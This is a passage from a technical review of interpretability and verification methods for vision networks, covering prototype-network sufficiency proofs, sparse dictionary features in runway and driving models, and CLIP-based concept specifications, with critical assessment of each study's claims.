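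One example is a network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins with five prototypes. The names in the table are only for the reader, since neither the training nor the network uses them. For one photograph, the activations are 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2. Their weighted sums are 47 for the emperor penguin and 115 for the royal penguin, so the network classifies the photograph as a royal penguin.

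If ProtoPNet displayed only the strongest match, the explanation would be that the bird is a royal penguin because its beak resembles a royal penguin's, with an activation of 8. This implies that no other activation exceeds 8. But the activations 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2 also fit that description, and they give scores of 137 for the emperor penguin and 115 for the royal penguin. The same explanation is therefore compatible with classifying the bird as an emperor penguin.

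Naming the two strongest matches is enough. The explanation then fixes the royal beak at 8 and the emperor's neck patch at 3, and limits the other three activations to between 0 and 3. To prove that this suffices, we give the emperor penguin every possible advantage within those limits:

| Prototype | Emperor weight | Royal weight | Worst-case activation | Effect on emperor's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
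| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 3 | +30 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 (fixed) | +30 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 3 | +6 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 (fixed) | −80 |
| Royal yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The emperor's best possible lead is 30 + 30 + 6 − 80 = −14, so the royal penguin wins in every case consistent with the explanation. If the explanation includes only the royal beak, the other activations can be as high as 8, and the emperor's best possible lead is 80 + 80 + 16 − 80 = 96.

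The general method works in the same way. For each rival class k, the software calculates the largest possible value of

$$\sum_j (w_{jk} - w_{jc})\, a_j$$

where w_jk is the weight of prototype j for class k and a_j is its activation. It uses the highest allowed activation where the prototype favours the rival and the lowest where it favours the predicted class c. If any rival could still win, the software adds the next-strongest prototype to the explanation and tries again. This takes only additions and multiplications, so it needs no solver and avoids the exponential search that pixel explanations require.

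### Using distances to rule out other matches

The limits in the penguin example are crude because they treat the five activations as independent. In the latent space, a patch that lies very close to one prototype cannot also lie close to another prototype far from the first. Soria and colleagues use this fact in two ways.

The triangle inequality limits the distance between a latent vector z and a prototype p_i if we know the distance from z to another prototype p_j:

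$$|d(z, p_j) - d(p_j, p_i)| \;\le\; d(z, p_i) \;\le\; d(z, p_j) + d(p_j, p_i)$$

Suppose a patch is at distance 1 from the "royal beak" prototype, and the "emperor beak" prototype is at distance 5 from "royal beak". The patch must be between 4 and 6 away from "emperor beak". With ProtoPNet's formula, its similarity to "emperor beak" is between 0.03 and 0.06, while its similarity to "royal beak" is 0.69. For this patch, knowing the distance to "royal beak" almost rules out a match with "emperor beak".

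The other method combines several known distances. If a patch is at distance 5 from prototype A, it lies on a sphere of radius 5 around A. If it is also at distance 5 from prototype B, it lies where the two spheres meet. When A and B are 8 apart, every such point is exactly 3 from the midpoint between them, so a sphere of radius 3 around the midpoint contains every possible position of the patch. If a third prototype C is 10 from that midpoint and equally far from A and B, the patch must be between 7 and 13 from C. The triangle inequality, applied to A or B alone, gives a wider range of about 5.8 to 15.8. Each additional known distance can shrink the sphere further.

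For prototypes a distance D apart, and distances r₁ and r₂ from the patch to each of them, the centre of the smaller sphere lies on the line through the prototypes, at

$$\frac{D^2 + r_1^2 - r_2^2}{2D}$$

from the first prototype. A negative value means that the centre lies on the far side of the first prototype, away from the second. The formula in the paper contains a square root instead and always places the centre towards the second prototype. With D = 4, r₁ = 3 and r₂ = 6, that is the wrong side, and the resulting sphere does not contain the patch. Software that used the formula as printed could therefore certify an explanation that is not sufficient. The error is easy to correct, but it shows that an assessor has to check the prover as well as its output. Soria and colleagues also had to widen some of their limits to allow for errors in the way that standard Python libraries calculate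 distances.

### How many prototypes a proof needs

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections, with ten prototypes per class. They then counted how many of the strongest matches an explanation had to name before it guaranteed the prediction:

| Images | Accuracy, % | Prototypes in network | Needed, all predictions | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
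| MNIST (digits) | 98 | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | none sampled |
| Stanford Cars | 90 | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 83 | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pet | 82 | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 84 | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 72 | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 62 | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

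ProtoPNet usually displays about ten matches, which on average was enough to guarantee an explanation only for handwritten digits. For birds, a guaranteed explanation had to include about 239 matches, more than anyone would read while checking a single decision. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the standard explanations from these networks are misleading, and that the need for so many components qualifies earlier claims about how interpretable the networks are.

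The second conclusion is sound, but the first goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A few very long explanations can raise an average a lot, so it does not reveal how many images need more than ten matches. For correctly classified cars, the average is only 12.3, so ten may be enough for many of them. The calculation also treats every combination of activations within the limits as possible, although the backbone may never produce some of them. For example, a photograph with the activations 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2 would have to match the beaks of both species strongly. When the calculation fails, the displayed matches do not prove the answer, but there may be no real photograph that fits the same explanation and gets a different label.

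The triangle inequality results suggest that impossible combinations matter. For correct predictions on CIFAR-10, the triangle inequality method needed 6.6 similarities instead of 36.9. The two figures are directly comparable because that network's latent grid has only one position.

On larger grids, a distance-based explanation has to specify which patch matches which prototype. For birds, it needed 671 patch-prototype pairs on average when the prediction was correct, but all 98,000 pairs in the network when the prediction was wrong, so in those cases the proof repeated the whole calculation. The sphere method did not finish within two days on the four collections with the most detailed images. On the other three, it needed more pairs than the triangle inequality did, even though its bounds are tighter.

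In all six collections that included wrong predictions, those predictions needed longer explanations. This is probably because the winning class tends to have a smaller lead when the network is wrong, so the explanation has to include more activations to rule out every other class. Soria and colleagues suggest using explanation length as a warning of uncertainty. A car could get a similar warning with less computation from the lead, which the network has already calculated. The paper does not test whether explanation length adds any information beyond the lead.

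### Shorter explanations from other designs

The original method works only for networks that measure Euclidean distance. In August 2026, *Beyond L2* (Soria et al.) extended it to other designs, each of which needed its own way of bounding the unknown similarities.

PIP-Net's prototype scores at each position sum to 1, so a score of 0.95 for one prototype leaves at most 0.05 for any other at that position. Its weights are also sparse and non-negative, so the software can determine the predicted class's score exactly by listing the few prototypes that contribute to it. It can then assume that every unlisted prototype is fully present when scoring the rival classes.

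For TesNet, the researchers replace distances with angles. If a patch is 20 degrees from prototype A, and prototypes A and B are 90 degrees apart, the patch is between 70 and 110 degrees from B, and its cosine similarity to B lies between −0.34 and 0.34. This requires latent vectors of equal length, so the researchers rescale TesNet's. For networks whose prototypes are probability distributions, they convert each similarity back into an ordinary distance. For ProtoPool, they bound both the highest similarity in the grid and the average that ProtoPool subtracts from it.

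The next table gives each network's accuracy in percent and the average number of prototypes in the shortest explanation that counts only prototypes. "Gaussian" is a ProtoPNet with probability distributions as prototypes. The prototype count for TesNet on pets is calculated from the 4.4 percent share of prototypes that the paper reports.

| Network | Birds, accuracy | Birds, prototypes | Flowers, accuracy | Flowers, prototypes | Pets, accuracy | Pets, prototypes |
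|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9 | 314 | 82.8 | 199 | 89.3 | 99 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5 | 67 | – | – | – | – |
| PIP-Net | 82.7 | 18 | 80.5 | 103 | 88.7 | 30 |
| TesNet | 86.8 | 58 | 81.9 | 295 | 93.2 | 16 |
| Gaussian | 81.4 | 95 | 72.8 | 257 | 87.5 | 63 |

Soria and colleagues say PIP-Net has the shortest explanations on every collection, and infer that sparse, non-negative weights make a network easier to verify. PIP-Net's explanations were the shortest on birds and flowers, but on pets TesNet needed about half as many prototypes and was 4.5 points more accurate. These results give no sign that shorter proofs require a less accurate network, since TesNet was the most accurate network on both birds and pets.

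The figures come from one trained network of each kind and may change with retraining. ProtoPNet needed 239 prototypes for birds in the first paper and 314 in the second, at almost the same accuracy. Explanation lengths also vary greatly between images. For PIP-Net on birds, the average is 18 and the standard deviation is 38, so most explanations must be short and a few very long.

Explanations that name only the strongest matches took between 0.03 and 2.1 seconds on average. TesNet's explanations for pets were the fastest, although the paper's discussion lists PIP-Net as the fastest, at about 0.07 seconds. Geometric methods, which use distances or angles, were much slower. For ProtoPNet on birds, the triangle inequality took about 3.5 minutes per image and the sphere method took 41 minutes. Both geometric methods timed out for TesNet and the Gaussian network on birds.

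A pedestrian detector with Feifel's design would gain little from this method. It has only four prototypes, so an engineer can list all four distances for any position. That list is a sufficient explanation, requires no search, and is short enough to read. The method becomes useful when a network has hundreds of prototypes and someone has to decide which ones to show.

### What the proof assumes

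An abductive latent explanation starts from the similarity scores, after the backbone has run. In the penguin example, the proof shows that an activation of 8 for "royal beak", 3 for the neck patch and at most 3 for everything else leads to the answer "royal penguin". It does not show that the photograph contains a beak, because the proof would still be correct if compression artefacts or a patch of snow had produced the 8.

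Pixel explanations cover the backbone, which is why they take so long and allow only small changes. To connect the two kinds of explanation, an engineer would have to prove that the similarity scores stay within certain limits for every image in a stated set. A solver would have to analyse the backbone to prove this, which brings back the same problems of long running times and small allowed changes.

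A prediction with a sufficient explanation can still be wrong. The bird classifier misclassified about 16 percent of its test photographs, and those predictions also have sufficient explanations.

The explanation also fixes the named activations at exact values, so it does not cover a second photograph with an activation of 7.9 instead of 8. An engineer could use the same arithmetic to prove a broader rule. In the penguin network, the emperor's best possible lead is negative for every photograph in which the royal beak's activation is above 6.6 and no other activation exceeds 3. This rule would be more useful in a safety argument than an explanation of one image, but someone would still have to test how reliably the backbone gives high "royal beak" scores to royal beaks and to nothing else.

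## Examining ordinary trained networks through their internal features

Most perception networks in use have no prototypes or concept scores. Their latent representations may still contain features that a person can recognise, and researchers have tried to find these after training and use them as safety evidence. This kind of post-hoc explanation is more ambitious than an attribution map because it is meant to show what the network represents as well as which pixels influenced an output.

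### Splitting a latent vector into features

The obvious place to look is the individual numbers in a latent vector, but a single number often rises for several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the latent space, and that the network represents a patch of an image by adding a few directions together:

$$z \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_m d_m$$

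Here z is the latent vector, d_j is a direction and a_j is its strength, which is zero for most directions. For example, describing the vector (3, 4) takes two numbers in ordinary coordinates, but only one, a strength of 5, with a dictionary that includes the direction (0.6, 0.8).

Sparse dictionary learning finds the directions and the strengths together from a large sample of latent vectors:

$$\min_{D,\,A}\; \|Z - DA\|^2 \quad \text{with at most } n \text{ nonzero entries in each column of } A$$

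Each column of Z is a latent vector, each column of D is a direction called an atom, and each column of A holds the atoms' strengths for one latent vector. K-SVD, an algorithm from 2006, keeps the atoms fixed while it chooses a few for each latent vector, then adjusts the atoms to reduce the remaining error, and repeats both steps.

A sparse autoencoder, which AnyBottle also uses to find its concepts, does the same job with a small neural network. Its encoder computes all the strengths in one pass, its decoder rebuilds the latent vector from them, and a penalty on large strengths keeps most of them at zero. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses one to turn each vector of 768 numbers into 8,192 strengths. *BlueGlass* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to the object detector Grounding DINO.

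Neither method needs concept labels or changes the network's weights. But an atom may not stand for anything a person could name, so someone has to look at the image patches that activate it most and guess what it represents.

### Locating runway corners with a very small head

The most complete attempt to turn such features into safety evidence is Valentin and colleagues' runway-landing study, published in May 2026. Their network estimates the positions of the runway's four corners from an image taken during an approach, and other software uses these estimates to calculate the aircraft's position. The runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and on a typical approach, an error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres.

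The backbone is a vision transformer called DINOv2-S. It divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 16 by 16 grid of patches and computes a latent vector of 384 numbers for each. For each corner k, the head has one weight vector w_k, which it uses to score every patch. It then averages the positions of the patch centres, giving more weight to patches with higher scores:

$$\text{position}_k = \sum_p \alpha_{pk}\, c_p, \qquad \alpha_{pk} = \frac{e^{\,w_k \cdot z_p}}{\sum_q e^{\,w_k \cdot z_q}}$$

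Here c_p is the centre of patch p and z_p is its latent vector. The head has only 4 × 384 = 1,536 parameters. Valentin and colleagues kept it that small so that it could do little computation of its own and the latent vectors would have to contain nearly everything needed to find the corners. They also chose a transformer over a convolutional backbone because they considered its latent vectors easier to analyse.

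The design is therefore partly ante-hoc, since the analysis came after training but was possible because the designers had prepared the network for it. The study does not compare the network with one that has a larger head or a convolutional backbone, so it does not show whether the designers' choices reduced accuracy.

The network's average error was 4.4 pixels on test images and 1.6 on training images. The median test error was 1.9 pixels. A version trained without the backbone's usual pretraining had an average test error of 7.4 pixels.

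### Separating the runway from the style of the image

K-SVD produced a dictionary of 512 atoms. With at most eight atoms active in any patch, the dictionary reproduced more than 90 percent of the variation in a held-out sample of latent vectors.

Valentin and colleagues then divided the atoms into content, such as runway edges and markings, and style, such as haze or the colours of a particular simulator. The images come from four sources, the flight simulator X-Plane, Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps, which show the same task in different visual styles. For each atom, they measured the share of patches in which it was active in each source, then divided the standard deviation of the four shares by their mean. An atom active in 4, 4, 5 and 3 percent of patches scores 0.18, and one active in 13, 1, 1 and 1 percent scores 1.30. Atoms below the median score count as content and the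 rest as style.

This rule needs no labels and does not depend on whether an atom helps the network find corners. But it always classifies half the atoms as content, regardless of how good the network is. It can also classify a shortcut as content. If grass borders most runways in all four sources, an atom for grass would be stable and therefore classified as content, even though finding a corner should not depend on grass. The researchers give clear skies as an example. None of the four sources consists of photographs from an aircraft's own camera, so an appearance common to rendered images could also be classified as content.

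To measure how much the head relies on each atom, they multiplied the size of the head's response to the atom by the atom's average strength over all patches:

$$\text{reliance}_j = \|W d_j\| \times \text{average of } |a_j|$$

The rows of W are the four weight vectors. Content atoms accounted for 82 percent of the total reliance, with a spread of about 5 percentage points across five seeds.

That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. Reliance depends partly on how active an atom is, and content atoms may be more active. If they made up 82 percent of all activity, a head with random weights would also score about 82 percent. Valentin and colleagues do not report this baseline. They found that content atoms accounted for 80 percent of reliance in the version trained from scratch, despite its much larger errors, and acknowledge that the score cannot explain the difference in performance.

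The reliance score can also be high for an atom that has no effect on the estimated corners, such as an atom for haze that is equally strong across the whole image. The head's output depends only on differences between patches, and this atom adds the same amount to every patch's score, leaving all the weights α unchanged. An atom active only at the four corners could determine the answer but have a low reliance score because it is rarely active.

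An engineer could settle the question by removing all the style atoms from the latent vectors, running the head again and measuring how far the corners move. The head is so small that this would take little computing, but the researchers left it for future work. For now, the visual evidence consists of four content atoms and four style atoms from a selection they describe as slightly curated. The content atoms do respond most strongly to patches with threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines.

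### A monitor that looks for runway features

The second part of the study uses the atoms while the aircraft is flying, to provide the monitoring of internal representations that Valentin and colleagues read EASA's guidance as requiring. The monitor combines the patches' latent vectors into one, using the same weights α as the head, and finds the eight atoms that best describe the result. It then estimates the probability that the image contains what the head needs:

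$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j \beta_j s_j)}}, \qquad b \le 0,\; \beta_j \ge 0$$

Here s_j is 1 if atom j is active and 0 otherwise. Since b cannot be positive, the monitor rejects an image by default, and each active atom can only make acceptance more likely. A penalty on the weights β sets most of them to zero. At the setting the researchers highlight, 34 of the 512 atoms had nonzero weights, and 78 percent of these were content atoms.

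The test used crops that contained the whole runway and crops from the same image collection in which all four corners lay outside the frame. The monitor reached an AUROC (also called AUC) of 0.96.

This is a good result for such a simple monitor, but how well it works in practice depends on the threshold. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor that wrongly rejected 1 percent of good images would catch only about 56 percent of the bad ones. The task is also easier than the one that matters most in flight. A crop without corners means the earlier software that finds the runway has failed badly, whereas a dangerous image might show the whole runway in fog and lead to an error of five pixels. The study does not test whether the monitor gives low scores to images with large corner errors, or compare it with simpler monitors.

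### Whether another dictionary would give the same features

An assessor who reads a list of 34 atoms will want to know whether a second analysis of the same network would produce the same list. Sparse autoencoders often produce a different one. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) retrained an autoencoder on DINOv2, the same family of backbones as in the runway network, and changed only the random seed. The similarity between the dictionaries was about 0.5, which the paper interprets as roughly half the concepts surviving. Classical dictionary learning gave more consistent dictionaries but reproduced the latent vectors less accurately.

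The paper's remedy was to build each dictionary atom as a weighted average of real data points. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found that the reported stability came from starting every run with the same dictionary. When two runs had different random starting points, the constrained dictionaries ended about 0.35 apart, compared with 0.17 for ordinary ones. The experiment used a language model, but the flaw in the original comparison does not depend on the kind of network.

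Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, attribute part of the inconsistency to the encoder, which has to estimate all the strengths in one pass. Their method instead solves a small optimisation problem for every latent vector:

$$\min_{a \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|z - Da - b\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j$$

Here b is a learned offset and λ controls how many strengths are zero. The similarity between dictionaries from different seeds averaged 0.84 across two vision and two language backbones. This is 17.6 percent above the average of six kinds of autoencoder, but only 1.9 percent above the best of them. Training also takes more computation.

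K-SVD also chooses the strengths separately for each vector, so the runway study's method is probably more stable than most. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that classical dictionary learning often recovers the same dictionary in theory and in practice. But in the comparison by Choi and colleagues, an autoencoder that chose atoms by matching pursuit, as the runway study does, had consistent atoms and much less consistent strengths. The runway monitor depends on which strengths are nonzero, so its developers would need to check the consistency of both atoms and strengths. Valentin and colleagues list stability across retraining among the remaining steps.

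A dictionary that comes out the same in every training run may still not contain the network's real features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial vectors from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Three of four autoencoder designs reproduced 71 percent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. On real language models, autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also warns that features can have plausible explanations without reappearing in another run. These experiments did not use images, but they give reason not to accept the runway atoms merely because they reproduce 90 percent of the variation and look sensible.

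### Finding and removing features in a driving model

Changing a feature and observing the effect gives stronger evidence than only looking at the feature. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) does this with two driving models, GTRS and iPad, which turn camera images and the car's speed and direction directly into a planned path. GTRS scores many candidate paths, with a separate head for each requirement, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and making progress.

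The researchers placed a sparse autoencoder with 256 features just before these heads. They grouped features that tended to be active together and named each group based on the scenes that activated it most. For example, one group responded to intersections and lane markings, and another to following other vehicles. To measure a feature's influence, they replaced its strength with its average value and recorded how much each score changed.

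The features for a car ahead affected every score, including the one for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that the model had learned a correlation, since a car close in front often means that both cars are waiting at a junction. This shortcut could fail when the model's own car is first in line at a red light. The replacement experiment supports the claim that the features influence the score, but the researchers did not test the model on red lights without a car ahead.

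They also found that removing the rear camera's image did not change the features in iPad at all. The model had apparently learned to ignore that camera, which a developer would want to know before relying on it.

Finally, they set three features in GTRS to zero and measured the driving scores again, where 1 is best:

| Measure | With autoencoder | Three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
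| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

The edited model also beat the original model without an autoencoder, which had an overall score of 0.524. The edited model drove more cautiously, making less progress but with fewer collisions and better lane discipline. The edit required no retraining.

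The improvement is weaker evidence that the features were interpreted correctly. The researchers chose one of the three edited features because it had a negative influence on several scores, and the other two because they correlated closely with it. They do not name a concept for any of the three. The car-ahead feature, which they highlight for its influence on the traffic-light score, was not among them, and that score was almost perfect before the edit. The edit therefore shows that engineers can use internal features to change behaviour without knowing what the features mean.

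Inserting the autoencoder also changed how the model drove. The chosen one lowered the overall score from 0.524 to 0.496, even though it reproduced 99.5 percent of the variation in the latent vectors. A larger one of the same type raised the score to 0.552 with no features removed. Scores across the five autoencoders of this type ranged from 0.418 to 0.552, a wider gap than the 0.096 gained by removing the three features. Comparing that gain with the effect of removing three random features, or of giving progress less weight, would show how much of it came from the analysis.

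An assessor would also have to decide which model to approve. An autoencoder used only for analysis describes the original network approximately. If the edited network is used in the car, the autoencoder becomes part of the driving software and needs the same testing as the rest.

### Requirements written in concepts

Dictionary learning starts from whatever features the network has. A developer may instead want to start from a requirement, such as "whenever the network predicts a truck, it should find wheels more strongly present than ears". Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, created a language called Con_spec for writing such statements. Its basic expressions compare the strengths of two concepts or state the network's prediction, and users combine them with "and", "or" and "not". The truck requirement becomes

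$$\text{predict}(\text{truck}) \Rightarrow \text{wheels} > \text{ears}$$

To check it, software needs a way to measure wheels and ears inside a network that was never trained to report them. The researchers borrowed this ability from CLIP, which places images and phrases in one shared space. They averaged CLIP's vectors for several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", to get a direction q for each concept. They then trained a map from the latent space of their network, a ResNet-18 classifier, to CLIP's image space:

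$$r(z) = Mz + t$$

The matrix M and vector t minimise the average squared distance between r(z) and CLIP's vector for the same image. The strength of a concept is the cosine of the angle between r(z) and q.

This makes the proof easy, because the network's head is a single linear layer. The length of r(z) is the same in both cosines and cancels out. With each q scaled to length 1, a solver only has to calculate

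$$\varepsilon = \max_{z \in B}\; (q_{\text{ears}} - q_{\text{wheels}}) \cdot (Mz + t)$$

over all latent vectors z in a set B that the head classifies as a truck. If ε is negative, wheels are stronger than ears for every one of them and the requirement is proved. Each check took no more than a few seconds. Unlike the sufficiency proofs that start from pixels, this calculation leaves out the backbone.

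### What the solver proved on RIVAL-10

The experiments used RIVAL-10, about 26,000 photographs in ten categories, labeled for 18 attributes such as wheels, wings and ears. From these labels, Mangal and colleagues derived 522 comparisons that should hold, 72 of them for trucks. They tried to prove only those that held for more than 95 percent of the training images.

The set B was a box in which each of the 512 numbers in the latent vector could range between its lowest and highest values among images the network classified as trucks. This box included many combinations of values that no photograph would produce, and the solver found violations there. Using only correctly classified images to build the box made the violations smaller, as did splitting the trucks into 11 smaller boxes and the cars into ten, based on shared patterns of internal activity.

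The researchers conclude that the properties hold only in small regions. Every requirement held in two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes, but each of those boxes had shrunk to a single latent vector, so each proof amounts to a calculation for one image.

They also interpret a small positive ε as a sign that a requirement is likely to hold. This does not follow, because ε measures the size of the worst violation, not how often violations occur. A solver's counterexample is also hard to use because it is a latent vector that may not correspond to any image.

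The proofs are only as meaningful as the map to CLIP. On test images, the map reproduced 79 percent of the variation in CLIP's vectors, and the expected comparisons mostly held, except for those involving text. But these results do not show whether the network itself represents wheels. If its latent vector recorded only "truck", the best map would send every truck to the average of CLIP's vectors for trucks, which is probably closer to "wheels" than to "ears". The requirement would then hold even though the information about wheels came entirely from CLIP.

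RIVAL-10 includes the outlines of the labelled attributes, so researchers could test this by erasing the wheels from photographs of trucks and checking whether the "wheels" score falls. Even if the score falls, the proof would not show that the network predicts "truck" because of the wheels. A concept bottleneck uses its concept scores to make the final decision, but here the head and the map both take the same latent vector as input, and the head never uses the "wheels" score. Mangal and colleagues therefore claim too much when they describe a proved requirement as a sign that the network predicts a truck for the right reasons.

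### Using CLIP to judge another network

Several of the same researchers later used the map to locate faults. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) started with the 163 test images that the ResNet-18 had misclassified, of which CLIP classified 145 correctly. For each of those 145, they mapped the ResNet's latent vector into CLIP's space and had CLIP classify the result. If CLIP's answer was correct, they concluded that the latent vector was good and attributed the error to the head (84 cases). Otherwise they attributed it to the backbone (61 cases).

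The researchers tested the method by randomising some weights in known parts of the network. When they damaged the head, the method correctly attributed 98 percent of the errors to it, and when they damaged the whole backbone, it attributed 91 percent to the backbone. But when they damaged only one late block of the backbone, the method wrongly attributed 72 percent of the errors to the head, so an engineer relying on it would usually have repaired the wrong part.

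Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that compares an image's concept scores with those typical of correct and incorrect predictions. The paper's summary reports about 80 percent accuracy in detecting misclassifications. The detailed results list detection rates between 50 and 100 percent for the ten categories, but only 16 percent overall. An overall rate can't be lower than the rate for every category, so the researchers must have calculated it differently or made an error. Either way, the test set contained only about 41 misclassified images, or about four per category.

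CLIP worked well as a judge here because the categories were easy for it. It classified 98.8 percent of the RIVAL-10 test images correctly, compared with 96.7 percent for the ResNet. Its labels for computer-generated shapes were much worse in the tests by Debole's group, and it may not reliably judge whether a distant, half-hidden pedestrian has a visible leg. Before using it for that, a developer would have to measure its accuracy for each concept on labelled street scenes, which requires some of the labelling that CLIP was supposed to save.

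### Searching for images that break a rule

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) raise a related objection to CLIP in *Attack logics, not outputs*, arguing that phrases can be ambiguous and that a model comparing images with phrases may not distinguish well between a circle and an octagon. They also note that simple visual properties may be clearest in a network's early layers, whereas the map to CLIP uses only one layer near the end.

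They propose to train a small linear detector for each concept, using labelled examples, and attach it to whichever layer represents that concept best. The network's own weights stay fixed. Software then searches for a slightly altered image that breaks a rule such as

$$\text{red} \wedge \text{octagonal} \Rightarrow \text{stop sign}$$

The search needs a measure of how nearly an image breaks the rule, so the researchers use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. One version multiplies the scores. If the detectors give 0.9 for red and 0.8 for octagonal, and the network gives 0.3 for stop sign, the rule's truth value is

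$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times (1 - 0.3) = 0.496$$

The software can calculate how each pixel affects this value and change the pixels to lower it, using the same techniques attackers use to make a network misclassify an image.

An ordinary attack might make the network miss a stop sign by suppressing its red detector. That would not break the rule that a red octagon is a stop sign, because the network no longer detects a red octagon. A search for violations of the rule has to find images in which the red and octagon detectors still respond but the network does not label the object a stop sign. With the reverse rule, that anything not octagonal is not a stop sign, the search can also find images that the network correctly labels as stop signs even though its octagon detector no longer responds. An ordinary attack would miss these because the final label is right.

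Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that the outputs that break such a rule are a subset of those that count as success for an ordinary attack, and they expect this to make the search more efficient. The proof does not establish that gain in efficiency, since a smaller set of outputs can be harder to reach. Their position paper contains no experiments, but they plan some on digits, traffic signs and ImageNet.

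The search can also find an image that causes an error in a concept detector rather than one that exposes a fault in the network. If the altered sign looks grey but the detector still classifies it as red, the rule is broken only because the detector is wrong. The researchers expect the detectors to be easier to attack than the network's logic because the detectors are noisy. However, the search produces an image, so a person can check whether the sign is still a red octagon. Failing to find a violation is much weaker evidence, because the search may have missed one.

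Engineers could use the images they find to retrain the network, but retraining changes the latent space that the concept detectors read. Dankworth and Schwalbe suggest freezing the early layers or retraining the detectors along with the network. Either way, engineers would have to measure the detectors' accuracy again before using them to check whether retraining had fixed the network.
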